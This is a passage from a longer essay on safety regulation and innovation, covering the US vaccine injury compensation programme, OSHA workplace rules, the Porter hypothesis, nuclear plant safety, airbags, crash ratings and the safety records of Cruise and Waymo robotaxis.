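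By 1986 the country had one maker of polio vaccine, one of the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, and two of DTP. Kim and colleagues also blame rising production costs and a market much smaller than the one for medicines. Like the polymer suppliers that abandoned implant makers, drug companies could give up vaccines and lose little of their business. HRSA, the federal agency that runs the fund, says in *About the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* that the lawsuits threatened to cause shortages and reduce vaccination rates.

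### Why vaccines differ from most products

A vaccinated child is less likely to infect other people, who pay the manufacturer nothing, so the manufacturer may collect little of the vaccine's value. The economist Amy Finkelstein estimates in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004) that vaccinating nearly all American infants against hepatitis B brought health benefits of about $7.5bn a year. The 1991 recommendation to do so raised manufacturers' expected revenue by $518m a year, or about 7 cents for each dollar of benefit.

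A firm in that position will stop selling once lawsuits cost it more than 7 percent of the benefit, and sooner if production is expensive. Like the firm in the first section's example, it would be dropping a worthwhile product because it collects too little of the value. Most firms can try to raise the price, but a vaccine maker cannot charge people who are protected by someone else's vaccination, and a higher price may leave more children unvaccinated.

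Courts also struggle to establish what caused a rare injury. Babies receive these vaccines at an age when some seizure disorders first appear anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that a vaccine causes seizures in one baby per million, and that five others per million have their first seizure in the same week by coincidence. Nobody can tell the six apart, so each has a one in six chance of having been injured by the vaccine. A court that requires causation to be more likely than not should therefore reject all six claims. A sympathetic jury might accept all six, and the manufacturer would pay for six times the harm it did. Neither outcome gives the firm a useful signal about how much to spend on safety.

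### How the 1986 Act works

The US *National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986* created a compensation programme that began taking claims in 1988. A family files a petition against the health secretary in the US Court of Federal Claims, where officials called special masters decide it (Congressional Research Service, *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters*, 2026). The manufacturer takes no part in the case.

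The family has to show that the vaccine caused the injury, but because the system is no-fault, it does not have to show that anyone was careless or that the vaccine was defective. An official injury table lists certain conditions for each vaccine and the time within which they must appear. If a child's illness matches the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves otherwise. For other injuries, the family must prove the link.

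Successful petitioners receive compensation for medical expenses and lost income. The Act limits payments to $250,000 for pain and suffering and $250,000 for a death, and Congress has never raised those limits. The programme also pays lawyers and expert witnesses, even in many cases that fail.

A tax on each dose pays for all this. From 1988 to 1992, according to Kim and colleagues, it was $4.56 for DTP, $4.44 for the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, 29 cents for oral polio vaccine and 6 cents for a diphtheria and tetanus vaccine without pertussis. Since 1997 the rate has been 75 cents for each disease a dose protects against.

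The Act also limits lawsuits in ordinary courts. A family must first go through the programme, and can sue only if it rejects the outcome or withdraws after 240 days without a decision. Even then, a manufacturer is not liable for "unavoidable" side effects if it made the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings. Following the FDA's labelling rules normally counts as a proper warning, which gives manufacturers a compliance defence. Families can still sue over a badly made batch.

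Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures in 1992, at six months old, after a DTP dose. After a special master rejected the family's petition, her parents sued the manufacturer, arguing that the injury was not "unavoidable" because a safer design would have prevented it. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled 6–2 that the Act bars every claim over a vaccine's design, even if a safer design existed. The majority reasoned that Congress had left design to the FDA and compensation to the fund. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, objecting that the ruling left nobody to ensure that manufacturers kept up with scientific advances.

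### Clinical trials after the shield

Finkelstein tested whether policies meant to increase the use of existing vaccines also led firms to develop new ones. The three policies were the legal shield, the hepatitis B recommendation and a 1993 decision that Medicare would pay the full cost of flu vaccination. Together they affected six diseases, counting measles, mumps and rubella as one, and diphtheria and tetanus as one. Finkelstein used an industry yearbook to count the new clinical trials for each disease from 1983 to 1999, and compared the six with 26 diseases that the policies did not affect.

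Before the policies, each affected disease had about 0.5 new trials a year. The policies added 1.2 to 1.3 a year, about two and a half times the starting level, and the increase lasted to the end of the data. From the seventh year of a policy onwards, the FDA also approved 0.3 to 0.4 more vaccines a year for each affected disease. Patents and animal tests, which measure earlier stages of research, did not rise significantly, although few vaccine inventions are patented and the data on animal tests are poor.

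The trials began within about a year, and nearly all the early ones came from firms that already sold vaccines. Finkelstein infers that manufacturers already had workable products that had not been worth testing. The policies made it profitable to finish those products, but there is little evidence that the policies led to new science.

The main estimate combines all three policies, so it does not show what the shield did alone. Finkelstein's yearly counts can be used to roughly separate their effects. The table gives the average number of new trials a year before and after each policy took effect.

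| Vaccine | Policy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whooping cough | Legal shield | 0.50 | 2.85 |
| Diphtheria and tetanus | Legal shield | 0.25 | 2.08 |
| Polio | Legal shield | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | Legal shield | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Hepatitis B | Recommended for all infants | 0.78 | 2.88 |
| Flu | Medicare coverage | 0.36 | 2.50 |

Trials for the unaffected diseases also increased over these years. Subtracting that increase leaves about 0.8 extra trials a year for the average shielded vaccine and about 1.8 for each of the two vaccines whose market grew. The shield's effect came entirely from whooping cough and from diphtheria and tetanus. Those two rows overlap because Finkelstein counts a trial of a combined vaccine once for each disease group it covers. More testing therefore followed the shield mainly where the existing vaccine had a known safety problem, and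 the shield made little difference to trials of polio or measles vaccines.

Kim and colleagues compared the effects of liability protection and Medicare coverage using data on 25 vaccines from 1980 to 1995. Liability protection raised output by about 4 million doses a year for each protected vaccine, mostly from the third year on. Medicare coverage raised output by up to 20 million doses and added about three clinical trials a year. The estimated effect of liability protection on trials was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

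Their comparison probably understates the effect of the liability protection, because its control group includes separate vaccines against measles, mumps, rubella and tetanus, which were also on the Act's injury table and so had the same protection. Kim and colleagues also left out trials of vaccines that combine several of the types they studied, and counted some flu trials once for each of three kinds of flu vaccine. Even so, both studies found that a larger market did more for vaccine development than protection from lawsuits did.

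More trials do not necessarily benefit the public. Finkelstein thinks most of the research the shield prompted was probably wasteful, because very good vaccines already existed for three of the four protected disease groups and new ones would mainly have taken sales from them. The waste was small, at about $20m a year per disease, and even a slight improvement in vaccination rates would have outweighed it. The flu policy did lead to valuable research. The existing flu vaccine was only 58 percent effective, and Finkelstein values the better one that followed at $4.3bn a year or more.

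### Whether lawsuits produced the safer vaccine

In the 1990s American doctors switched to an acellular whooping-cough vaccine, which contains purified pieces of the bacterium and causes far fewer fevers and convulsions. Lawsuits may not have caused the switch, even though a manufacturer facing dozens of suits has a strong reason to adopt a safer design.

The dates do not fit this explanation well. Japan had been using acellular vaccines since 1981, so American firms knew of a safer design throughout the worst years of litigation. Yet Finkelstein's data show only two new whooping-cough trials from 1983 to 1987, followed by 14 from 1988 to 1990, as the shield took effect. Firms had reason to wait, because a new vaccine could bring new suits and would give lawyers evidence against the old one. Fear of creating such evidence also led Unison to shelve its electronic aircraft ignition.

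The shield may not be the full explanation either. A large Swedish trial of two Japanese acellular vaccines reported its results in 1988, which could have encouraged American firms regardless of the law. Finkelstein's comparison with other diseases can't remove the effect of news about one vaccine. The lawsuits and the publicity around them may also have started laboratory work that reached trials only later. The evidence best fits the view that lawsuits made a safer vaccine desirable and the shield made it less risky to launch. Even with both, the FDA did not approve acellular vaccines for older children until 1991 or for infants until 1996, 15 years after Japan had adopted them.

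The new vaccine's protection fades sooner than the old one's. Parents who feared the old vaccine may have valued the change anyway, but it leaves people less protected if they are exposed to whooping cough years later.

*Repeal the 1986 Vaccine Injury Law* (2026), a petition by the Vaccine Safety Research Foundation, which campaigns against the shield, raises a second objection, that immunity removes "a fundamental incentive for rigorous safety testing". This is partly right as economic theory. The fund pays the injured, but a manufacturer whose vaccine injures fewer children pays the same tax. The early rates reflected the danger of each type of vaccine, with the pertussis part adding $4.50 to a dose. Today's uniform rate does not, which repeats the mistake of insurers who ignored how dangerous their customers' products were. A tax based on each product's injury record would restore some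 of the incentive, although such records are unreliable when injuries are very rare.

Manufacturers still have other reasons to make vaccines safe. The FDA must approve each product, and sales depend largely on official recommendations, which can be withdrawn. In 1999 the maker of the first rotavirus vaccine withdrew it after researchers linked it to a rare bowel blockage. Two other companies each tested a successor on more than 60,000 infants before the FDA approved it, although the Act covered these vaccines too. The example shows that a regulator can demand thorough testing without the threat of lawsuits, but it doesn't show whether manufacturers look for improvements that no regulator demands. The studies by Finkelstein and by Kim and colleagues counted trials and doses but did not measure whether vaccines became safer.

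### The programme in 2026

Robert Malone, a prominent critic of vaccine makers' legal protection, cites HRSA figures in *Congress Gave Big Pharma Immunity. Vaccine Victims Got the Bill* (2026). Since 1988 the programme has paid 12,588 of the 25,652 petitions it has decided, at a total cost of about $5.5bn, or about $440,000 per successful petition. HRSA notes that petitioners can receive a settlement without a finding that a vaccine injured them, so the number paid is not a count of vaccine injuries.

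The programme is slower than Congress intended. In *It's time to fix vaccine injury compensation* (CIDRAP, University of Minnesota), the legal scholar Dorit Reiss attributes the backlog to a shortage of special masters and other staff. The delays also weaken manufacturers' protection from lawsuits, because a family still waiting after 240 days can leave the programme and sue. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) reports that more petitioners have been leaving. One petitioner said her lawyer had encouraged her to file only so that she could leave, although she wanted compensation from the programme.

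Merck faces mass litigation in federal court over Gardasil, its vaccine against human papillomavirus. Most of the claimants went through the programme first, and in 2025 an appeals court ruled that those who had not done so in time could not join. Manufacturers therefore still face lawsuits under the Act, though on narrower grounds.

The programme does not cover COVID-19 vaccines. People who say these vaccines injured them must apply to a separate, much less generous fund for emergency medical products. According to Malone, that fund has paid fewer than one in a hundred of the COVID vaccine claims it has decided. A bill by Representatives Lloyd Doggett, a Democrat, and Lloyd Smucker, a Republican, would move these claims into the main programme. It would also appoint more special masters, raise the $250,000 limits and give families five years to file instead of three. Reiss supports the bill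 and notes that many earlier attempts at reform failed.

The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime anti-vaccine activist, announced his own measures on 8 October 2026. They include a clinic at the National Institutes of Health, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). The measures leave the liability shield in place, since only Congress can repeal it. Better monitoring could provide some of the information about injuries that lawsuits would otherwise reveal. But the payments may increase the number of reports even if the number of injuries stays the same, which would make the data harder to interpret.

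*The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*, a review by the American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, warns that major changes to the programme could affect manufacturers' incentives. Manufacturers value their protection from lawsuits. Executives interviewed by Finkelstein described the 1986 Act as a huge boost, and the industry lobbied for similar cover for the anthrax vaccine after the attacks of September 2001. These statements are self-interested, but several manufacturers did leave the market in the 1980s. Repeal would restore a reason to improve vaccine designs, but it would also expose manufacturers to the costs that drove those companies out. Neither study suggests that the public would gain enough from better designs to justify that exposure.

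## Factories and power plants: safety rules and productivity

In 1974 American plastics companies predicted that a rule limiting workers' exposure to vinyl chloride would shut down their whole industry, and they were badly wrong. Vinyl chloride is the gas they use to make PVC, the plastic in pipes, flooring and cable insulation.

### The vinyl chloride limit

In January 1974 the manufacturer B. F. Goodrich reported that three men from its PVC plant in Louisville had died of angiosarcoma, a liver cancer that kills at most 30 Americans in a normal year. Other companies soon found cases, and the count reached 13. In his appeals court opinion in *Society of the Plastics Industry, Inc. v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration*, Clark (1975) recounts that Dow Chemical had recommended a limit of 50 parts per million (ppm) for vinyl chloride in the air in 1961, but the industry kept to 500.

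The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, cut the limit to 50 ppm in April 1974. Within days, researchers working for the industry reported that mice breathing 50 ppm developed the same cancer. In October OSHA set a limit of 1 ppm averaged over eight hours, about the lowest level that instruments could reliably detect. The industry had asked for an average of 10 ppm, to take effect two years later.

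The best-known forecast came from the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, which the industry's trade association had hired. In August 1974, the trade article *Availability of Polyvinyl Chloride for Wire and Cable Threatened* reported the forecast as a loss of 1.7 to 2.2 million jobs and $65bn to $90bn of production a year. The firm assumed that every PVC plant in the country would close at once, so its figures measured how much other industries depended on PVC rather than the cost of cleaning up the plants. OSHA's consultant estimated that cost at about $1bn.

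Manufacturers challenged the rule in court, arguing that it was impossible to meet. Clark rejected the argument, writing that the manufacturers "simply need more faith in their own technological potentialities". Goodrich had already cut average exposure in several plants from 35–40 ppm to 12–13 ppm in a few months.

The industry met the limit within about 18 months and spent $228m to $278m, roughly a quarter of the consultant's estimate, according to *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress. Some older plants had a harder time. The trade article *PVC makers move to mop up monomer emissions* reported in November 1975 that Uniroyal would close a decades-old plant in Ohio because of the cost of meeting workplace and environmental rules.

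### How the plants recovered the gas

Much of the gas escaped from the PVC itself. The reaction that makes PVC leaves some vinyl chloride trapped in the plastic particles, and it leaked out when workers dried, stored and shipped them and when customers heated the plastic to shape it. Krause's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Stripping of PVC Resins* describes the solution Goodrich's engineers developed. Pumps send the wet plastic to the top of a tall column, and rising steam drives out the gas as the plastic flows down. A condenser then removes most of the water from the vapour, and the plant compresses and cools the remaining vinyl chloride for reuse. The dried plastic normally contains less than 1 ppm of vinyl chloride.

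Goodrich went from laboratory work to a final design in ten months and had columns running in all five of its American plants a year later. Engineers had generally believed that so much heat would ruin the plastic, so they had little reason to try it until the cancer cases forced them to. Goodrich offered the process for licence in 1975, which gave it a new source of income.

The recovered gas paid for only a small part of the clean-up. Clark puts the industry's output at 5.4bn pounds of PVC a year and the price of vinyl chloride at 7.41 cents a pound. Even on the generous assumption that the gas that used to escape amounted to 3 percent of the plastic's weight, it was worth about $12m a year and would take about 20 years to repay the industry's spending. The process also made production more efficient, but nobody has published a full account of the gains.

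Workers in many plants still climbed into the reaction vessels to chip hardened plastic off the walls, which exposed them to a high concentration of the gas. Safer methods were already in use. For five years, the Japanese company Shin-Etsu had used a coating that kept the plastic from sticking, and Union Carbide had cleaned its vessels with solvent for about ten years. The industry therefore had the room for improvement that Galasso and Luo's model requires, and outsiders could have seen this in advance because most firms were not using the safer methods.

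### Forecasts and outcomes for eight workplace rules

The Office of Technology Assessment compared forecasts with outcomes for eight OSHA rules to check whether the vinyl chloride case was typical. It studied one industry or group of industries for each rule. The amounts in each row of the table are in dollars of a single year.

| Rule and industry | Forecast | Outcome | Main reason for the difference |
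|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 (plastics) | About $1bn in total | $228m–278m | Compliance was easier than expected |
| Cotton dust, 1978 (textile mills) | $280m a year | $83m a year | Mills bought modern machines |
| Lead, 1978 (lead recycling) | $150m of investment | $20m at most | Firms left out most of the required equipment |
| Ethylene oxide, 1984 (hospitals) | $24m a year | Somewhat more | Many hospitals went far below the limit |
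| Formaldehyde, 1987 (foundries) | $11m a year | $6m a year | Foundries switched to different resins |
| Grain dust, 1987 (grain storage and mills) | $41m–69m a year | Unknown | Too little data |
| Power presses, 1988 (manufacturing) | $49m–77m a year, with savings of $182m | Almost no use of the new method | Nobody would certify the machines |
| Work platforms, 1989 (tall buildings) | Net saving of $1.7m a year | Between a saving of $0.6m and a cost of $0.4m | Developers put up fewer towers |

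Firms in plastics, textiles and foundries complied for half the forecast cost or less. The forecasts were high partly because OSHA had to convince courts that a rule was feasible. It therefore based its estimates on equipment already on the market, such as fans and enclosures, and gave little weight to the chance that firms would find something cheaper.

Low spending was not always a good sign. Lead recyclers, which melt down old batteries, spent little because they relied on respirators and better hygiene instead of the ventilation and new processes that the rule required. Workers' blood contained less lead than before, but most plants still exceeded even the old limit on lead in the air. The only American smelter to adopt the most promising new technology went bankrupt.

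Four of the rules led to new production technology with benefits beyond safety. Textile mills replaced old machines with faster ones that also gave off less dust, and the share of workers with a crippling lung disease fell from 20 percent to about 1 percent. Foreign competition was pushing the mills to modernise anyway, so the rule accounts for only part of their higher productivity. Hospitals got sterilisers with built-in controls on ethylene oxide, a toxic germ-killing gas, at little extra cost. Foundries' suppliers improved their low-formaldehyde resins and then sold them abroad.

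Fear of lawsuits had opposite effects in two of the cases. Some hospitals cut exposure far below the legal limit, partly to protect themselves against future claims. The power press rule allowed American factories to use an electronic sensor, already common in Western Europe, that starts a metal-stamping press without the operator moving a switch. The sensor made presses more productive and at least as safe. But OSHA required an independent body to certify each installation, and insurers and testing organisations refused because the fees were too small to justify the risk of being sued. Six years later almost no American factory had adopted it. Like DuPont with its implant polymers, the certifiers could avoid the risk by refusing the work.

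The Office of Technology Assessment warns that its eight cases are not a representative sample. It chose many rules that looked expensive or difficult, which makes the low costs more impressive. A 2004 campaign paper, *Not Too Costly, After All*, argues that federal agencies frequently overestimate what their rules cost, with examples from air pollution to furniture. Those examples were chosen to support the argument, so they can't show how often agencies underestimate costs. Hospitals spent more than forecast, for example, and OSHA underestimated the cost of ventilation for the foundries that installed it.

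### The Porter hypothesis

In 1990 Michael Porter criticised American product liability as extreme and uncertain. He took a much more favourable view of environmental rules, but the two positions are compatible. In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, Porter and van der Linde (1995) defend only well-designed rules, and they argue that one advantage of such rules is less uncertainty about whether an investment will pay.

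Economists often object that firms would already be using a cleaner process if it were profitable. Porter and van der Linde reply that managers have limited attention and overlook many good investments. In one programme, the US Environmental Protection Agency advised companies on saving electricity. Nearly 80 percent of the lighting projects repaid their cost within two years, yet the companies had not carried them out before joining.

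A rule can direct managers' attention to waste of this kind. Robbins, a Massachusetts jewellery company, faced closure for breaking the limits on its waste water. It spent $220,000 on a system that purified and reused the water, instead of about $500,000 on a conventional treatment plant. The system saved more than $115,000 a year, so it paid for itself in about two years, and the cleaner water improved the plating. Porter and van der Linde call such gains innovation offsets. They think strict rules produce more of them, because a firm can meet a lax rule by adding a filter but has to redesign its process to meet a strict one. The vinyl chloride case partly supports this, since Goodrich had nearly reached the 10 ppm limit the industry preferred before it installed its stripping columns.

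Jaffe and Palmer, in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (1997), divided the Porter hypothesis into three versions that later researchers have kept:

- The weak version holds that regulation leads firms to innovate in ways that help them comply. The firm may still be worse off, because it could have spent the research money on something more profitable.
- The narrow version holds that only some rules encourage innovation, namely those that set a target and let firms choose how to reach it.
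- The strong version holds that a rule can push firms into finding improvements that more than repay its cost.

Vinyl chloride fits the weak version well. The known gains are too small to establish the strong one.

Jaffe and Palmer studied American manufacturing industries from the mid-1970s to about 1990. After allowing for an industry's size and fixed characteristics and for nationwide trends, they found that it spent more on R&D soon after it spent more on pollution control, but they found little evidence that it received more patents. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (2013), a review of the research, puts the link at 0.15 percent more R&D for each 1 percent more spent on compliance.

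The extra R&D may have gone to testing rather than invention, but the patent data could also have missed real inventions. The patent office classifies patents by technology, not by the industry that needed them. The foundries' new resins came from their suppliers, so an industry-level study would probably credit such inventions to the chemical industry, not the foundries. Viscusi and Moore's study of liability also found more R&D under moderate pressure, but it too could not show that firms invented more as a result.

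The 2013 review found the evidence for the weak version fairly clear and the evidence for the strong version mixed. Cohen and Tubb (2018) combined more than 2,000 estimates from 103 studies of how environmental rules affect competitiveness. Most were not statistically significant. Positive effects were more common in studies of whole countries or regions than in studies of firms, which suggests that some of the benefit goes to companies other than the regulated ones. But countries with strict rules may also be richer and better governed, which could produce the same pattern.

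Researchers disagree about the narrow version too. Fabrizi and colleagues (2018) found that market-based policies in Europe, such as pollution taxes, were associated with more green patents, while other rules mostly were not. Hassan and Rousselière (2022), using the same index of policy strictness, found roughly the reverse.

The economists Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney challenged the strong version most directly. The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* summarises their estimate that the United States spent $102bn on pollution control in 1992 and recovered less than $2bn of it through offsets. Those figures leave out improvements that firms never recorded as savings from regulation, but even if the true offsets were ten times larger, they would cover less than a fifth of the cost. Robbins and similar companies show that a rule can pay for itself, but Porter and van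 der Linde chose them as examples of success, so they are poor evidence of what happens to a typical firm.

### Safety inspections chosen at random

Case studies and industry totals cannot show what firms would have done without the rule, and workplace safety has the same problem. Deaths per 100,000 American workers fell from 17 in 1972, soon after OSHA began work, to 8 in 1993, but over the same years many people moved from factories to safer service jobs. The effect of inspections is also hard to judge, because inspectors usually visit workplaces that have just had an accident or a complaint. Injuries at those places tend to fall afterwards even without an inspection, since an unusually bad year is seldom followed by another.

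California's safety agency avoided this by choosing some of its inspections at random from workplaces in dangerous industries. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a 2012 paper in *Science* by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, compares 409 workplaces that the agency randomly inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that it could have chosen but did not. Because the agency chose at random, later differences between the groups probably came from the inspections.

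Injuries fell by 9.4 percent and the cost of injury claims fell by 26 percent at the inspected workplaces, relative to the others. Levine, Toffel and Johnson estimate that an average inspection saved about $355,000 in medical costs and lost earnings over five years. They found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, had worse credit ratings or were more likely to close.

This is much stronger evidence than the studies of environmental rules, but it answers a narrower question. Both groups had to obey the same safety rules, so the study measures the effect of enforcement, not of the rules themselves. The fall in injuries could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 16 percent. There may have been job losses that the study did not detect, but with an effect on injuries this clear, heavy costs should have shown up in sales or survival. The study supports the view that safety enforcement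 does less economic damage than firms fear, but it did not measure innovation, so it gives no evidence that enforcement makes firms more inventive.

### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

Nuclear power is a test of whether safety and output can rise together over decades. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, but nobody had warned the Pennsylvania operators.

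Within a year, the companies that ran American reactors had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants and share reports of mishaps. Teams that include staff from other plants visit each site about every two years and grade it. INPO shows the grades to the companies' chief executives but not to the public, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums.

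Companies had reason to police their competitors because a second accident could have turned the public against every plant. INPO could also rely on the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to punish companies that ignored it. In 1987 the commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years, and after the shutdown it pressed the owner until senior executives left.

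Reactor output was slow to improve. According to the US Energy Information Administration, American reactors produced about 65 percent of their maximum possible output in 1978 and 56 percent in 1980, partly because regulators ordered changes that kept some of them shut. The figure was still 57 percent in 1987, then rose to 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000, and has been near or above 90 percent in most years since. Raising 100 equal reactors from 57 to 90 percent adds as much electricity as building 58 more that run at 57 percent.

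INPO probably helped, but its effect is impossible to isolate because every American operator joined. Operators also learned to refuel faster and less often, and some of the worst plants closed. The fastest improvement came in the late 1990s, when many states began to open their electricity markets to competition.

Those market reforms allow a better comparison. Around 2000, utilities whose prices were set by state regulators sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found that the changes in regulation and ownership raised output by about 10 percent, mostly because the reactors spent less time shut down. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared safety before and after the sales with safety at reactors that utilities kept, using records such as unplanned shutdowns,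 fires and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety improved after the sales, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect it to earn more. The extra output did not appear to put the public at greater risk.

The cost of shutdowns gives the owners of nuclear plants a reason to invest in safety. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 a megawatt-hour earns $960,000 a day. When it stops, the owner loses nearly all of that revenue but saves little, because fuel is cheap and staff and loans must still be paid. A worn pump or a careless operator can cause a shutdown or an accident, so maintenance and training reduce both risks. A utility that could pass its costs on to customers had less to lose from a shutdown. Legal liability gives a weaker incentive, because the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the industry must pay after an accident.

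Hausman's measures have an important gap because serious accidents are too rare to appear in such data. The precautions against them may also never save a day of production. A second backup generator, for example, costs money every year and might never run. Owners who want to keep their plants running have good reason to fix pumps but much less reason to buy that generator, so preventing serious accidents depends more on the regulator.

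### The cost of new plants

New reactors fared much worse. The accident led regulators to demand changes to plants still under construction, and builders had to tear out and redo finished work. The Congressional Budget Office reported in 2008 that 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost about three times their builders' first estimates. Those estimates were far too low, whereas the forecasts for most of OSHA's rules were too high. A plastics company could choose the cheapest way to reach 1 ppm in a plant that was already earning money, but a reactor builder had to follow detailed designs that changed during construction and pay interest on its loans for every year of delay.

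Safety rules explain only part of the increase. Reactors begun in 1966 and 1967 already cost about twice their estimates, and companies eventually cancelled every reactor ordered between 1974 and the accident. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that the cost of the thick buildings that enclose American reactors more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Safety regulation was only part of the reason, and falling productivity on building sites was another major cause.

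In 2012 the regulator approved the first new American reactors since the accident, two units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. They entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost around $35bn, compared with an original estimate of $14bn. Work began before the detailed design was complete, the main contractor went bankrupt, and the industry had lost much of its skill in building reactors. As with premarket approval for medical devices, licensing was the greatest burden for products not yet on the market, while the owners of old plants could spread the cost of stricter rules over decades of sales.

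## Cars and robotaxis: crash tests, permits and verdicts

The car market is a good place to study whether safety sells when buyers can see it, because car buyers ride in the product and can compare its safety equipment before paying. People who buy PVC pipe or electricity rarely learn how safe the factory or reactor was.

### The airbag

In 1969 the US government first proposed requiring cars to protect their occupants automatically, with either airbags or self-fastening seat belts. Carmakers objected to the cost and feared lawsuits over bags that failed or inflated by mistake. In 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca, then Ford's president, complained to President Nixon about safety rules, and the government delayed the requirement. The Supreme Court wrote in 1983 that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag".

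General Motors offered airbags as an option on some of its larger cars from 1974 to 1976. It sold only about 10,000 cars with them, far fewer than planned, and dropped the option. Carmakers took this as proof that safety does not sell. The sales were a poor test of demand, because few buyers knew of anyone an airbag had saved.

Buyers pay for safety in general. Mark Dreyfus and Kip Viscusi (1995) compared the prices of cars that almost 3,000 American households owned, and inferred that buyers valued a life saved at $2.6m to $3.7m. Suppose a driver has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in a car over the car's lifetime, and an airbag cuts that by 12 percent, about what regulators later measured. At $3m a life, the airbag is worth $360. Optional airbags cost several hundred dollars in the 1980s, so an average buyer might have hesitated, and a driver who felt safer than average would have refused.

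A 1984 rule required automatic crash protection in a growing share of new cars from the 1987 model year but let carmakers choose the method. Many chose automatic belts, which were cheaper than airbags but unpopular with drivers. Chrysler, now run by Iacocca, had made driver airbags standard on its American-built cars by 1990, and he promoted them in advertisements. Congress required front airbags only from the 1998 model year, after most carmakers had adopted them. The economists Fred Mannering and Clifford Winston (1995) attributed the spread of airbags to rising demand as drivers learned that the devices worked. Regulation probably helped create that demand by putting enough airbags on the road for buyers to hear about them.

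The rule also contributed to a dangerous design, because carmakers had to protect an unbelted, average-sized man in a 30 mph crash, which required a forceful bag. Between 1990 and 2008, inflating airbags killed about 290 people in low-speed crashes, many of them children and small adults. From 1997, regulators let carmakers use gentler bags. Even so, front airbags had saved more than 50,000 American lives by 2017, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

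Lawsuits seem to have mattered less. Most states had adopted strict liability by the mid-1970s, yet for the next ten years almost no ordinary car had an airbag. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Supreme Court barred a claim over a 1987 car without an airbag, because the 1984 rule had deliberately given makers a choice of passive restraints. In his chapter on cars in Huber and Litan's 1991 collection, John Graham concluded that consumer demand, regulation and engineers' sense of professional duty would have brought the main safety improvements without liability. His conclusion rests on case histories, so it is weak evidence.

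### Crash ratings

NHTSA began publishing crash-test results in 1979 and turned them into star ratings for the 1994 model year. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, added its own ratings in 1995. The ratings gave carmakers an outside comparison with every competitor, which Cirrus never had for its parachute.

The effect of ratings is hard to separate from that of regulation when both cover the same kind of crash. In 2012, however, IIHS introduced a test that no federal rule required, in which only the front corner of the car hits a barrier. Of the first 11 mid-size luxury cars tested, only three were rated good or acceptable. Carmakers could already be sued over such crashes, but many strengthened their cars' structures only after IIHS published the results, so the new information is the most likely cause of the change.

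Published crash ratings give carmakers a strong incentive to improve safety, but only in what the tests measure. IIHS had crashed cars only on the driver's side. In 2016 it tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one did well enough there to earn a good rating. IIHS then began rating the passenger's side too, and carmakers improved it.

Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst (2017) found that since the 1990s NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator, has mostly required technology that carmakers were already installing widely. Such rules bring safety equipment to the cheapest cars but do little to encourage companies to invent it.

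### Cruise and Waymo

Passengers cannot inspect a robotaxi's software, so California checks companies before they can sell rides. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) describes how the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) first licenses testing with a safety driver, then testing without one, and finally commercial operation, while a second agency licenses companies to carry passengers and charge them. In August 2023 the second agency allowed Cruise, then owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco.

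Chen and Shladover compared the two companies' driverless cars with Uber's human drivers in the city.

| Operator | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers, 2020 | 139.0m | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Waymo, driverless | 0.99m | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, unpaid rides | 0.46m | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, paid rides | 0.27m | 17 | 63.9 |

The comparison with Uber is unreliable, because driverless-car companies had to report even minor bumps and Uber's drivers may not have. The gap between Cruise and Waymo is more informative. At Waymo's rate, Cruise would have had about 10 crashes instead of 44. That difference is too large to be luck, though the two companies may have driven different streets at different hours. Cruise was meanwhile advertising 65 percent fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers, using a benchmark of about 65 human crashes per million miles, four times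 the Uber figure.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. Lawyers hired by Cruise found that staff had tried to play the full video for officials but had not pointed out what it showed. In 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report with NHTSA and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. That December General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, after spending more than $10bn on it.

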